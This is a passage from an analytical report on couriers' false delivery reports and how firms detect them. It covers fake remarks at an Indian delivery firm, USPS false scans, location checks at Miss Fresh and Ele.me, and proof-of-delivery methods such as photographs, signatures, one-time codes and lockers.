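| No attempt and no remark | 1.75 | 2.8% |
| Total | 63.01 | 100% |

Arora and colleagues state that couriers entered fake remarks for 1.77% of parcels, but their averages imply a higher rate. An average of 2.70 fake remarks per courier-day over 46,086 courier-days gives about 124,000, or 4.3% of the 2.9 million parcels. Even as a share of the 3.4 million parcels in the original data, that would be 3.7%. The 4.3% figure is safer because the four results in the table add up exactly to the daily total. On that basis, about one in eight of the reasons couriers gave for failed deliveries was fake.

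### The effect on the next day's deliveries

Arora and colleagues studied whether an extra fake remark reduces the number of parcels a courier delivers the next day. Comparing days after many fakes with days after few can give the wrong answer, because couriers choose which parcels to fake. If they pick parcels that will be easy to deliver the next day, that day's total will look good even if the faking did harm. A simple regression indeed showed almost no effect, with 0.02 more deliveries per fake.

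They therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects a courier's later deliveries only by changing the number of fakes the courier enters. They chose the average number of fake remarks that co-workers at the same centre entered over the previous seven days. Couriers at a centre have separate delivery areas, so one courier's fakes should not directly change another's workload.

The method first predicts each courier's fakes from the co-workers' average. Each extra fake per co-worker was associated with 0.40 fewer fakes by the courier, perhaps because couriers expected closer scrutiny when fakes at their centre were common. The method then relates the next day's deliveries to the predicted fakes instead of the actual ones, which should remove the effect of the courier's own choice of easy parcels. Both steps adjust for workload, lasting differences between couriers, conditions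 on each date, and conditions at each centre in each week.

With this method, one extra fake remark reduced the next day's deliveries by 0.625, or 1.60% of the average. First-attempt deliveries fell by 0.682, or 1.86%. These are the losses from each additional fake remark, not from all fake remarks combined. The firm-wide estimate of 24,000 lost deliveries a day also assumes one more fake remark per courier, applying the 1.60% to all 1.5 million daily deliveries.

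The loss probably occurs because couriers rush to deliver yesterday's faked parcels before anyone asks about them. An extra false report led to 0.12 more successful deliveries of previously faked parcels, while deliveries of fresh parcels fell. Interviews supported the idea that couriers know which customers are easy to reach. Faked parcels also took a median of 4.15 minutes to deliver on the later attempt, compared with 6.41 minutes for fresh ones.

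The simple regression showed no loss, so confidence in the 1.60% estimate depends on the instrument. If co-workers' fakes lead a manager to watch everyone more closely, a courier might enter fewer fakes and also work harder. The method would then attribute the extra deliveries to the reduction in fakes and overstate the harm from fakes. Arora and colleagues argue against such a direct effect and obtained consistent results with other time windows and with two matching methods. The loss is plausible, but its size is less certain than the count of flagged remarks.

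### Undetected fakes and intent

Both organisations found most of their suspected fakes by comparing a report with the device's location, so they mainly counted fakes by couriers who were in the wrong place. This comparison may miss a courier who stands outside the right building, doesn't ring the bell and enters "customer unavailable". The number of such fakes is unknown, and more location data will not reveal it. The comparison may also flag true reports as fake, because GPS is often inaccurate in Indian cities and many addresses are vague. Arora and colleagues repeated their analysis with a stricter definition of a fake remark and reached the same conclusions.

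Inspecting the parcels themselves catches some false scans that location data miss. At Lakeview, the auditors examined 46 parcels that were in the office before the carriers arrived, and seven already had a "delivered" scan. This small-scale state check works only for parcels still at the office, and the auditors chose the 46 themselves, so the result does not give an overall error rate.

Intent is even harder to establish. *Encino Branch, Encino, CA* (USPS Office of Inspector General, 2025) describes 27 parcels found at carriers' desks one morning. Nineteen of them had a scan for "held at post office at customer's request" and, seconds later, another for "delivered". The unit's managers said that carriers had instructions to scan held mail twice. They attributed the instructions to their superiors but could produce no document to prove it. If the managers were right, the false "delivered"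 scans look like fraud but were entered by carriers doing what they thought was their job.

Employees sometimes admit to false reporting. FreightWaves' *USPS responds to claims of its handling of late mail* quotes a letter to senators from an official of the Inspector General's office about a different audit, of mail processing plants. According to the letter, four employees admitted that they had failed to report delayed mail, and one of them admitted manipulating data at management's direction. The letter also mentions parcels scanned as undeliverable "to stop the clock". Postal management denied one of the alleged instructions, to scan a barcode early. Scan data alone could not have shown who directed the manipulation, and they may not show who used the scanner. In the 2017 audit, the user was difficult to identify for about 105 million scans, 5% of the total.

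### When an honest report brings a reprimand

The Indian firm's rules already allowed couriers to mark a parcel as "not attempted" if they had been unable to get to it. Couriers seldom did. The interviews suggest they were deterred by having to account for their undelivered parcels to the centre manager, in front of their colleagues, at the end of each day. "We get scolded for pending items, so I have to attempt all," one courier said.

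A parcel with no attempt was certain to bring a reprimand. The penalty for a fake remark was harsher, but it came later and only if the fake was detected. In the faking inequality, the meeting raised h, the penalty for admitting failure, to a level comparable to pF, the expected penalty for a fake. Money was a small part of the incentive, since couriers earned a fixed salary and one of them put his bonus for the month at 184 rupees, a little over $2. So a firm that removes payment per delivery can still give couriers a strong incentive to fake reports if its managers shame them for honest ones.

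This explanation rests on interviews and the pattern of entries, because the firm did not experiment with varying the reprimand. Some couriers still risked a reprimand by leaving an average of 1.75 parcels a day with no attempt and no remark. Arora and colleagues think they did this when a false report seemed likely to be discovered, for instance because the customer might complain.

Arora and colleagues recommend discussing misconduct more openly at the evening meetings. They reason that couriers fear public reprimand and enter fewer fakes when their co-workers have entered many. This could work if the discussion is only about fakes, because it would raise F. But if managers also criticise honest failures at these meetings, h rises too and the benefit may disappear. Arora and colleagues also consider a workplace where "not attempted" never leads to a reprimand, but dismiss it as unrealistic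 because managers can't fully trust couriers. The inequality requires much less than full trust. The firm could keep a mild penalty for skipped parcels, as long as the penalty for admitting one in private is clearly smaller than the expected penalty for a fake.

Until November 2015, the Postal Service's scanners had no code for a parcel that the carrier had simply failed to deliver. A new "Delivery Delay" code then let supervisors record this without ending the parcel's measured delivery time, but in 2017 the auditors found that supervisors at six of the 12 units they visited were not using it. Some did not know it existed. Others said they could not use it because district officials thought it would encourage carriers not to scan and deliver parcels every day.

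Their worry was reasonable, but the policy made supervisors choose between an open failure on the end-of-day list and a false code, and staff typically entered the false code. Neither the Lakeview audit nor the 2025 review tested whether false scans became rarer after July 2017, when carriers could enter the accurate status themselves.

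## Field trials of location checks on delivery platforms

The Postal Service's auditors and the Indian delivery firm compared couriers' reports with their locations afterwards. Two Chinese companies also used location when a courier made a report, so the app could refuse or question it while the courier was still on the job. Miss Fresh, an online grocer also known in English as Daily Fresh, wanted to stop couriers from marking orders as delivered before they got there. Ele.me, Alibaba's food-delivery platform, wanted to know when couriers really reached the restaurant. Both companies had trouble with honest couriers who seemed to be in the wrong place.

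### The 300-metre geofence at Miss Fresh

Instant-delivery customers typically expect their orders within 30 to 60 minutes, and late couriers risk a penalty. A late courier could avoid the penalty by signing off the order (marking it as delivered) while still on the way. According to *How LBS Tech Eliminated Fake Delivery Sign‑Offs at Daily Fresh*, Miss Fresh's own account of its location-based services, many customers complained about false sign-offs every day, and most of them eventually stopped buying. By the third quarter of 2020, the company considered false sign-offs its worst delivery problem.

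Ideally, customers would confirm each delivery, but most don't do so right away, so Miss Fresh used a geofence. Its app blocked couriers from signing off a delivery if their position was more than 300 metres from the coordinates of the address. About 5% of orders failed this test. Couriers could appeal, but the reviewing staff had too little information to judge the appeals, and Miss Fresh dropped the rule in less than a week.

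Some of the errors came from the addresses. Customers chose a point on a map when they entered an address, and the map could be wrong. In one residential community that the company checked by hand, 3 of the 26 available points were wrong. Of the 2,670 addresses that customers had created there, 54 were more than 300 metres off and 17 more than a kilometre off. At least 2% of the addresses in that community would therefore have failed the test even if every courier's phone had worked perfectly. A large community in Guangzhou had a single point at its centre, more than 1.2 kilometres from some of the homes. Another 1% to 2% of customers entered a house number that didn't match the point they had chosen. Ruan, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Actual Delivery Locations from Mis-Annotated Couriers' Trajectories*, also conclude that converting a written address into coordinates is not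 enough to find the delivery location, and add that customers differ in where they want to receive their parcels.

The courier's recorded position could be wrong too. Miss Fresh puts the error at 5 to 10 metres for satellite positioning, 10 to 200 metres for Wi-Fi and 10 to 2,000 metres for mobile phone masts. Tall buildings block satellite signals, and a phone in a lift has to rely on the less accurate methods, so its recorded position can jump while the courier is standing at the customer's door. This problem, called location drift, is worse on cheap phones.

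In other cases both positions were correct and the courier was still honest. Military bases, some campuses and some housing compounds do not let couriers in. Couriers also sometimes handed over the groceries but forgot to sign off until after they had left. A geofence can't distinguish a late sign-off from a false one, because it uses only the courier's position at the moment of reporting.

### Looking for a stop before the sign-off

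Miss Fresh's next system used the courier's whole route. Couriers could report a problem with a sign-off, and software then checked whether they had stopped at the address before signing off.

The software first corrected for drift by dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last reliable one and the courier's speed and direction. The estimate was within 200 metres in 76.3% of cases. The software then scored each recorded point on features such as speed and turning angle, and discarded points that implied implausible movements. If the remaining track had too many gaps, the software did not make an automatic decision. Otherwise it looked for a stop, meaning consecutive points close together in time and space.

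A stop counted only if it was close enough to the address. Miss Fresh set a maximum distance for each building, using its own address database, which it had by then built from past deliveries. If it knew only the customer's community, university or factory, a stop anywhere inside the boundary counted. A delivery was legitimate if the stop came before the sign-off, and the sign-off was fake if the stop came only afterwards.

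A courier who delivers the groceries and signs off ten minutes later from another street passes this test. Faking a delivery also takes more effort, because the courier has to go to the address and wait there. But passing doesn't show that the customer received anything. If a large community is mapped only by its boundary, a stop at one customer's building could also make a false sign-off for another customer there look legitimate.

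Miss Fresh reports an accuracy of 96.1%, calculated as

accuracy = (reported orders − wrong accusations − missed fakes) / reported orders

The accuracy figure combines two errors with very different consequences, missing a fake report and wrongly accusing an honest courier. Suppose that couriers report 1,000 orders and 100 of the reports are fake. An accuracy of 96.1% means 39 mistakes. If all 39 are missed fakes, the system catches the other 61 and accuses nobody wrongly. If all 39 are wrong accusations, it catches every fake but also accuses 39 honest couriers, who make up 28% of the accused. Software that accepted every report would be 90% accurate here without catching any fakes. The formula also leaves out unreported orders, so the 96.1% does not cover false sign-offs that nobody questioned.

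Couriers could appeal an automatic decision, and a staff member would then replay the delivery on a map. This lets an honest courier explain a locked gate or a wrong address. However, the replay tool uses the same logic as the software, so bad location data could cause errors in both. Calling the customer would be a more independent check.

Once automatic detection was more than 95% accurate, the company began to fine couriers for false sign-offs. It says the rate of false sign-offs fell sharply after it announced the fines, but its English account gives no figure. The faking inequality predicts a fall, because the fines raised F and the better detection raised p.

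But the company had no comparison group, and it changed several things at around the same time. One of its measures was the share of orders signed off more than 500 metres from the address. Correcting the addresses would lower that share even if couriers faked sign-offs as often as before. Customer complaints are better evidence because they don't depend on coordinates. Miss Fresh says that complaints also fell, and that the improvement was strongly correlated with detection accuracy. Detection and fines together plausibly reduced false sign-offs, but the evidence can't separate their effects from those of the new address database.

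### Early arrival reports at Ele.me

Ele.me's couriers also report each step of an order by hand. When an order is late, Ele.me compensates the customer and then charges either the merchant or the courier, depending mainly on how long the courier waited at the shop, counted from the reported arrival. A courier who reaches a restaurant at 12:10 and leaves with the food at 12:12 can report arriving at 12:02, which makes a two-minute wait look like ten minutes and the kitchen appear to have caused the delay.

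*TransLoc* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2020) gives this penalty as a reason for early reports. *From Conception to Retirement* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a paper on Ele.me's first Bluetooth system, reports that couriers also exaggerated their progress to get better orders from the scheduling system. Other errors were unintentional, since couriers sometimes forgot to report or had their hands full.

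Ele.me already had a geofence, which required couriers to be within about 500 metres of the merchant to report an arrival. A courier walking at a normal pace could therefore report about six minutes early, and GPS can't show whether a courier in a shopping centre is on the right floor. The rule also blocked honest reports. Among 433 negative comments about the app's performance in one month, 23 were about inaccurate location, 14 about slow location and 11 about being unable to report an arrival at the merchant. Ding and colleagues attribute the failed reports mainly to GPS drift indoors. A smaller radius would have reduced early reports but blocked more honest ones.

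Ele.me's researchers used Bluetooth beacons to find out when couriers really arrived at shops. A beacon is a small device that constantly broadcasts an identifying code. When a courier's phone comes close enough to receive the code, the app sends it to a server, which looks up the shop and records the time. Bluetooth's short range makes it more precise than GPS indoors.

The beacons showed that only 28.6% of reported arrivals were within a minute of the true time, and 19.6% were more than ten minutes early. It is unclear how many shops these figures cover. *Nationwide Deployment and Operation of a Virtual Arrival Detection System* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2021) attributes them to one month of orders and a system with beacons at 12,109 merchants in Shanghai. TransLoc gives the same two percentages for a one-week study with beacons at 27 merchants in a single shopping centre. Two separate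 datasets are unlikely to match so exactly, so it is safer to treat the figures as evidence about one shopping centre.

Yang and colleagues also found that 55.2% of reports were more than a minute early and only 1.6% were more than a minute late. Another 28.6% were accurate, and the paper does not explain the remaining 14.6%. Even so, the imbalance between early and late reports is too large to come from random forgetfulness, which would mostly make reports late.

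### Correcting reports instead of blocking them

The TransLoc system uses couriers' reporting habits to estimate their true arrival times. Some couriers regularly report much too early, and others are usually accurate. For outdoor shops, GPS can show roughly when a courier arrived, so the system can learn how far off that courier's reports tend to be. It then adapts that estimate to indoor shops, with the constraint that a courier cannot reach a shop before entering the building.

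This works only if couriers behave similarly indoors and outdoors. A statistical test found no difference between the two patterns for 75.8% of couriers, but this doesn't show that the patterns are the same, since a test with little data per courier would often miss a real difference. The estimates were still useful. For indoor shops, 42% were within ten seconds of the beacon time and 60% within 30 seconds, although some large misses raised the average error to 133 seconds.

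A platform can therefore learn from reports it knows to be false, provided they are consistently false. This is good enough for estimating when food will be ready or which courier is nearby. It would be a poor basis for fines, because the system's assessment of each report depends partly on the courier's past behaviour, so a courier with a bad record would look guilty even when reporting honestly. Couriers who knew the platform was subtracting eight minutes from their reports might start reporting even earlier.

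### From beacons to merchants' phones

Ele.me installed 12,109 beacons in shops between January and March 2018 to detect when couriers arrived. The system, called aBeacon, had detected 98% of arrivals in a small pilot, but it did less well in ordinary shops. The company's business managers often put the beacons in poor positions. At one restaurant with two entrances, a wall blocked the signal for couriers who used one of them, and the beacon detected only 46% of arrivals. Shops closed, batteries ran out and people damaged the devices. More than half of the beacons stopped working within a year, and by April 2020 Ele.me was retiring the system.

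Its successor, VALID, turned merchants' phones into beacons. Most merchants already took orders on a phone, so Ele.me added the broadcasting function to its merchant app and asked for consent during installation. VALID began operating nationwide in December 2018. By January 2021, it covered 530,859 indoor merchants in 364 cities and had processed 3.9 billion orders.

Both systems changed their codes every day. With a fixed code, someone could record a restaurant's signal and replay it at the entrance of the shopping centre, making couriers appear to have arrived. In VALID, the server calculated each new code from a secret number and the time, then sent it to the merchant's phone. A copied code therefore worked only until the next change. Ele.me considered changing codes every hour, which would have protected better against copying. But phones that lost their connection would then have broadcast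 outdated codes more often, and the system would have failed more often to detect couriers who had really arrived.

Ding and colleagues measured VALID's reliability as the share of real arrivals that it detected. Nationwide, they inferred real arrivals from deliveries, because a courier who delivered an order must have arrived to collect it. This inference holds even if the courier reported the delivery a few minutes early, as long as the food reached the customer. The table compares these results with those for aBeacon.

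| Setting | What broadcast the code | Arrivals detected |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot in 18 shops | Purchased beacons | 98% |
| Shanghai, couriers with iPhones | aBeacon devices | 84.8% |
| Shanghai, couriers with Android phones | aBeacon devices | 75.2% |
| Shanghai trial of VALID | Merchants' phones | 80.8% |
| Nationwide operation of VALID | Merchants' Android phones | 84% |
| Nationwide operation of VALID | Merchants' iPhones | 38% |

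iPhones were good at receiving codes but bad at broadcasting them, because an update to Apple's operating system stopped apps from broadcasting in the background. VALID also missed arrivals when merchants took their phones out of the shop or couriers collected food at the door. Very short visits were harder to detect, and couriers used phones of 5,251 different models.

A missed detection is therefore much stronger evidence that the courier is absent when the merchant has an Android phone than when the merchant has an iPhone. VALID misses 16% of couriers who are present at shops with Android phones and 62% at shops with iPhones. If it never detects an absent courier, a missed detection multiplies the odds that the courier is absent by about 6 at shops with Android phones, but by only 1.6 at shops with iPhones. A rule that refused every undetected arrival would have blocked most honest couriers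 at shops with iPhones.

The reliability figure does not cover false detections. A courier who walks past a restaurant on the way to another may receive its code, and TransLoc found that phones received a signal for about as long at shops that couriers passed as at shops where they collected food. Detection therefore shows that a courier was near the shop, but not that they had come to collect the order.

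In slides for the aBeacon paper, Ding and colleagues conclude that Bluetooth beacons are not reliable enough for regulating couriers, and they recommend combining Bluetooth with GPS and manual reports. VALID combined Bluetooth with manual reports. The app reported an arrival automatically when the merchant's phone was a reliable beacon, and otherwise couriers could report it themselves.

Most of the benefit Alibaba claims for the two systems is in scheduling. Alibaba Cloud's *How Bluetooth Beacons Revolutionized Food‑Delivery Rider Tracking* reports that aBeacon reduced the rate of late orders by 0.24% after a year, compared with more than 10,000 merchants without beacons. For VALID, researchers compared merchants who used the system with nearby merchants who did not, and estimated that it reduced the rate by 0.7 percentage points and saved $7.9 million. Merchants chose whether to take part,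 so some of the difference may exist because better-organised shops were more likely to join.

### A warning that couriers could dismiss

Ele.me also tested whether VALID could make couriers report more honestly. If a courier tried to report an arrival before VALID had detected one, the app displayed a warning. The courier could choose "Try Later" and wait, or "Confirm" and report the arrival anyway.

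Before the change, 36.1% of manual reports were within 30 seconds of the time VALID detected. This share rose to 49.5% after three months and 50.3% after ten. The test covered about 89,000 couriers, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The total rise of 14.2 percentage points is in the share of reports, so it does not measure how many couriers changed, although Ding and colleagues describe it as 14.2% of couriers improving their behaviour.

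The trial also measured agreement with VALID, which is not quite the same as accuracy. Suppose a courier enters a restaurant at 12:10 and VALID picks up the signal at 12:13. If the courier tries to report the arrival at 12:10, sees the warning and waits until 12:13, the report becomes less accurate but agrees better with VALID. The trial had no control group, so other changes over the ten months could have contributed to the rise.

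In one city, the researchers used physical beacons and GPS tracks to check whether each warning was correct for three months after the warning was introduced. In the first month, couriers confirmed that they had arrived after about half of the wrong warnings and chose to wait after about half of the correct ones. Later they confirmed their arrival after more of the wrong warnings, as the researchers had hoped, but they waited less often after correct ones, and more and more couriers told the app they had arrived when they had not.

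Ele.me did not penalise couriers for dismissing a warning with a false "Confirm", and an early report was likely to bring a penalty only if the order became extremely late, such as by an hour. "Confirm" also made the warning go away, while "Try Later" gave a busy courier another task. In the faking inequality, pF was therefore very small, while honesty was a minor but real nuisance. A warning can help couriers who have made a mistake, which may explain why most of the improvement came early, but it does little to deter a courier who knows that the report is false.

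Confirmations after wrong warnings grew in number, which Ding and colleagues take as a sign that couriers were correcting the system, but the same pattern would appear if couriers had learned to press "Confirm" every time. A better test is how much more often couriers confirmed after wrong warnings than after correct ones. In the first month they confirmed after about half of each, so a click gave almost no information about whether the courier had arrived.

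This is a problem for the planned successor, VALID+, because Ele.me intended to train it on these clicks. If couriers confirm nearly everything, many correct warnings will count as wrong in the training data, and the new system may learn to accept early reports. The researchers were working on ways to filter the clicks, for instance by looking for shops with many confirmations from otherwise accurate couriers, which would suggest a broken beacon. Checking a random sample of clicks against physical beacons would give more reliable labels but cost more.

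### Merchants who control the signal

VALID prevents couriers from controlling the evidence of their arrival, but it gives merchants some control over it because they can switch off the broadcast at any time. A restaurant that is behind with its orders could switch it off while a courier waits at the counter, then switch it back on when the food is ready. VALID would record a late arrival, and the courier might be penalized for the kitchen's delay.

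Ding and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and report very few complaints about it. They explain that couriers still report their arrival manually and sometimes take timestamped photographs as proof. The low number of complaints is only mildly reassuring, because a courier may not know that the broadcast was off, and VALID also misses arrivals for innocent reasons. A log of when each merchant switched the broadcast on and off would help. Ele.me already had such data, which it used to calculate an 85% participation rate, and could have checked it for shops that often switched off while an order was running late.

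Merchants can also distort the location that a platform checks against. *ALWAES* (Jiang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) describes errors in shops' recorded positions that merchants may introduce for profit, and platforms can afford to survey only a limited number of locations. If a geofence is drawn around a false position, couriers at the real shop will fail the check. Evidence from the other party to a delivery is therefore most useful when that party has nothing to gain from a false record, unlike a restaurant that may have to pay for a late order.

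### What location checks cost honest couriers

A false rejection wastes a courier's time even if an appeal later succeeds. At Miss Fresh's 5% rate, a courier with 40 deliveries a day would be unable to sign off two of them on average. Couriers with cheap phones or routes through tall buildings will also fail the test more often without being less honest.

Location data also affect how customers judge couriers. Meng, Shi and colleagues interviewed 17 couriers and 23 customers of Chinese food-delivery platforms (*When Data Becomes Judgment*, 2026). Customers often took a motionless dot on the map as a sign of laziness, although the courier might have been waiting for food or have lost phone signal. One courier said GPS freezes made normal movement look like an unauthorised stop. Couriers had to explain such problems themselves, usually by messaging customers.

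Some couriers changed their behaviour to look better on the map. One knew faster shortcuts but stayed on the recommended route, because the shortcuts had no phone signal and the courier would "disappear from the map". Another moved around a little during long waits. Both were doing their jobs, but they managed the location record much as a dishonest courier might. A platform that judges couriers by their tracks may therefore get normal-looking tracks but slower deliveries. Moving around during a wait could even make a courier fail a test like Miss Fresh's, which treats location points close together as proof of a stop. The interviews can't show how common these habits are, because the participants were few and were recruited through social media.

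The location checks also subject couriers to surveillance. TransLoc used positions that couriers' phones uploaded every 20 seconds, and VALID also read the phones' motion sensors to decide when to scan for Bluetooth signals. According to Ding and colleagues, the sensor data stayed on the phone and the platform deleted raw location data after three months. Couriers and merchants consented through the apps' user agreements, but the researchers say couriers were obliged to join VALID while merchants could decline, so couriers' consent was much less free. The researchers' privacy test estimated how easily an outsider could identify merchants from their Bluetooth codes, but did not examine what the platform could learn about couriers.

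One courier in Meng and colleagues' study wanted the app to record automatically when couriers reach and leave a restaurant, so that customers could see who caused a delay. VALID collects almost exactly this information. The couriers' main objection was that the platform knew about slow kitchens and combined orders but left them to explain the delays. Giving couriers access to the evidence about them, and showing customers the reason for a delay, would address much of this objection while keeping the check.

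Locating couriers indoors remains difficult despite better technology. After VALID, members of the same group built a system that needs neither beacons nor indoor maps. In *P2-Loc*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested it for a month on the phones of 4,075 couriers around 79 merchants, and it located couriers more accurately than the earlier methods they compared. But in *Indoor Localization from Large-Scale Poor-Quality Crowdsourcing Wifi Data for On-Demand Delivery*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) still describe poor data and difficult deployment as obstacles.

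### Removing the fine for being late

Chinese platforms have since begun to change the penalties that gave couriers a reason to report early. Sixth Tone's *Never Too Late* describes a pilot in which Meituan, another large food-delivery platform, replaced fines for late delivery with a points system, in Quanzhou in December 2024 and in 22 cities by August 2025. Ele.me committed to phasing out its late penalties in a 2025 agreement with couriers' representatives in Shanghai. Li (2025), in *Ease the 'Electronic Whip' on Couriers*, calls this China's first agreement on platform algorithms and labour rules, and notes that Ele.me is now called Taobao Instant Commerce.

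In the faking inequality, these reforms lower h, which is what a courier loses by reporting honestly, whereas Miss Fresh raised pF. Lowering h does not punish anyone for a GPS error, but it may not entirely remove the motive to fake reports, because losing points can also hurt a courier. Under newer platform rules described by Sixth Tone, a delay in preparing the food will not affect a rider's service score. This is fairer to couriers who wait for slow kitchens, but if the platform uses the courier's own reported arrival time to decide who caused the delay, an early report can still shift the blame to the kitchen. Meituan introduced its points system city by city, so it could compare arrival reports in cities with and without fines and estimate how much early reporting the fines had caused.

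## Case reports on photographs, signatures, codes and altered records

A location check can show at most that a courier's phone was near the right door, so platforms ask for other proof that the parcel changed hands. News reports, court cases and company statements describe how this proof can fail, but they don't show how often it does.

### How a business requests proof

Uber's *Proof of Delivery*, a technical page for businesses that use its couriers, lists five checks: signature, barcode, photograph, identification and PIN. The business chooses the checks when it creates the order, and can set different ones for pickup, drop-off and return. After a delivery, Uber sends the business a link to any photograph or signature, and the result and time of any barcode scan.

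Some of Uber's choices depend on the type of delivery. It switches on the photograph automatically when the courier will leave the order at the door, and advises against it when the customer comes out to collect. For alcohol, tobacco and prescription medicines, the courier must photograph the recipient's identity document. Couriers who can't complete that check have to take the goods back, which gives them a defined next step when they honestly fail.

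Uber suggests a signature or PIN for valuable retail goods, but a barcode or photograph for restaurants with frequent fraud. The restaurant proofs make sense for cheap meals because the customer doesn't have to come to the door, but a courier can produce either one without the customer. The page doesn't specify who commits the fraud. A photograph is a reasonable defence against customers who deny receiving their food, but a much weaker one against couriers.

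### Photographs

According to Dataconomy (2026), Byrne Hobart, a writer in Austin, Texas, posted a delivery photograph on X on 27 December 2025. He wrote that a DoorDash courier had accepted his order, immediately marked it as delivered and submitted an AI-generated picture of the food on his doorstep. The Takeout's *DoorDash AI Delivery Scam Gets One Driver Banned In Texas* reports that DoorDash confirmed the story and banned the courier's account. Another Austin customer described a similar picture from a courier with the same display name.

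Small (2026), in *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery*, wrote that the real door looked nothing like the image, but The Takeout found that the image roughly matched the leaded glass, the tiled porch and the doormat. If it did match, the courier must have known what the door looked like. DoorDash lets couriers see proof-of-delivery photographs from earlier orders so that they can find the right spot, and Hobart suspected that the courier used one of these to make the fake.

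How the picture got into the app is still unclear. In *He matched your door windows perfectly*, Good quotes one courier who said the app accepts stored pictures and another who said it doesn't. Hobart guessed that the courier in this case had used a modified phone and faked its GPS position. In its published statement, DoorDash confirmed the fraud but did not explain the method.

A courier can also cheat with a genuine photograph. Daily Dot's *DoorDash Driver Goes Viral After Delivering Food and Taking It* (2026) describes a clip from June 2026, apparently from a customer's security camera. A woman puts a bag of food at the door, steps back to photograph it, then picks it up and walks away. Nothing in the clip identifies the delivery company, and some viewers thought it was staged. Even if it was, the trick needs no technical skill, so someone has very likely tried it.

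Better detection of AI images might have caught the Austin courier, but not the courier in the clip, who took a real photograph in the right place. A courier who leaves the food and one who takes it can submit identical photographs. Requiring a photograph does help against couriers who never came, provided they can't fake it. To show that the customer got the food, a firm needs evidence from after the photograph, such as the customer's reply or doorbell camera footage.

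Customers are also well placed to spot a fake photograph, because they know their own front doors. A reviewer at the platform might have only earlier photographs for comparison, and a convincing fake may be copied from one of them. Uber leaves it to the merchant to show the photograph to the customer, so merchants who don't show it miss an easy and fairly independent check.

### Signatures and identity documents

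A signature is meant to link the parcel to a person. Uber's courier collects it in the app, and the business can also ask for the signer's name and relationship to the recipient. But the platform usually has no earlier signature to compare it with, and one scrawled with a finger on a phone screen would be hard to compare anyway. A courier can also sign in the customer's place. iCarry, an Indian shipping company, lists unclear or missing signatures among the common sources of delivery disputes, though it sells a code-based alternative and so has a reason to emphasise these problems.

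Requiring signatures may still deter some couriers, because a forged signature is harder to explain as a mistake than a wrong swipe. In the faking inequality, the requirement may therefore raise the penalty F more than the chance of detection p.

A photograph of an identity document is stronger evidence, because the courier normally has to meet someone who holds the document and the platform can compare the name with the order. It is also far more intrusive, and few customers would want a stranger to photograph their passport for a grocery delivery. This check therefore suits goods for which the law already requires proof of age or identity.

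### Barcodes and swapped contents

A barcode scan records when a label was scanned and, if the scanner has GPS, where. Uber recommends barcode scans for grocers whose orders often get mixed up, and scanning at both pickup and drop-off can catch a courier who has taken the wrong bag. But the postal auditors found that carriers can scan a photograph of the barcode after the parcel has gone.

An accurate delivery scan does not show what is in the box. Outlook Money describes a Mumbai customer who paid 111,793 rupees for an iPhone through Flipkart, an Indian online retailer, in April 2023. The parcel arrived the next day with beard oil inside. The delivery record was correct that a parcel had reached the right person, but the intended task was to deliver a phone. The customer complained to Flipkart but got no refund or replacement, and a consumer commission later held the company responsible.

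The label also can't show whether a swap took place at the seller's warehouse, in a sorting centre or in the courier's van. Punjab Kesari's *Noida : ई-कॉमर्स कंपनियों के साथ बड़ा खेल* (2026) reports that in August 2026 police in Noida, near Delhi, arrested five people accused of replacing expensive goods with fakes before delivery. If such a gang leaves the original label on the box, every later scan will succeed.

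Mondaq reports another Indian case, in which a Delhi consumer commission found Amazon and a seller responsible for delivering the wrong laptop. The commission suggested that platforms or couriers keep photographs or video of handovers. These would help reveal wrong contents only if someone opens the parcel on camera, because a video of a sealed box changing hands adds little to the barcode scan.

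### Codes held by the customer

The courier can't complete the delivery in the app without a PIN or one-time password (OTP) from the customer. A random guess at a four-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so guessing is not a serious threat if the platform limits the number of tries.

Asking the customer for the code is much easier. A courier could phone, claim that the app needs the code before the parcel can leave the depot, and never turn up. In The Indian Express, a cyber expert named Sharma describes a recurring pattern of delivery agents misusing one-time passwords and of orders marked as delivered before they arrive. Sharma also mentions fraudsters who break into customers' accounts and change the delivery details. This is an expert's impression, without a count of cases.

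In more detailed cases, customers gave the code at the door without checking the goods. Flipkart's "open box" delivery lets customers inspect goods before accepting them. 91mobiles, an Indian technology site, reports that Flipkart's support staff refused one customer a return and called this their "final stance". Flipkart explained that the customer had given the courier the code without opening the parcel. After the customer complained publicly and a relative went to the police, Flipkart said it had processed a refund.

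The code was evidence that the courier had met someone who knew it, but Flipkart's staff apparently treated it as proof that the customer had also accepted the contents. Giving the code too early can therefore be worse for a customer than having no code, because the customer must argue against their own confirmation. Prahaar's *Online Shopping Scam* (2026), a newspaper report on a gang that stole goods through deliveries, warns shoppers in its headline to avoid a mistake before sharing their OTP.

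Checking a delivery before accepting it doesn't always prevent a dispute. In an Indian consumer commission case published by LiveLaw (2026), a buyer said that the courier had brought a Qubo Q500 air purifier instead of the Q600 they had ordered. The buyer asked for the delivery to be marked as failed under the open-box policy, but the dispute still led to a legal complaint. A customer can withhold a code but can't make the courier record the refusal correctly. A "reject" button in the customer's app would let them record it without relying on the courier.

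Whoever goes first in the exchange also takes a risk. A courier who gets the code first can leave with the parcel, and a customer who gets the parcel first can refuse to give the code, leaving an honest courier without proof of delivery. The risk is small at the door, where the two steps are seconds apart, but greater if the customer gives the code over the phone an hour earlier. The message containing the code should therefore tell customers to share it only when the goods are in front of them.

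Codes also cause false rejections. The customer may be out or asleep, or their phone may be dead, and a relative who answers the door may not know the code. Each failure requires a second trip, so couriers under pressure to avoid one have a reason to ask for codes in advance.

### Lockers

A courier can leave a parcel in a locker instead of handing it to the customer at home. Typically, the courier scans the parcel, a compartment opens, and the locker records when the door closes and sends the customer a code. The locker's log links the parcel's label to a compartment and a time, and the courier doesn't control that log.

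However, a simple door sensor can't tell a full compartment from an empty one. A courier could scan the parcel, open and close the door and keep the goods, much like the woman in the June 2026 clip. A scale or camera inside the compartment would make this harder. When the customer later opens the door, the log records a second event that the courier didn't produce, but this still can't settle a dispute if the customer reports an empty compartment. These weaknesses are inferred from the basic design, not from documented thefts, and some lockers may already have better sensors.

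### Rented accounts

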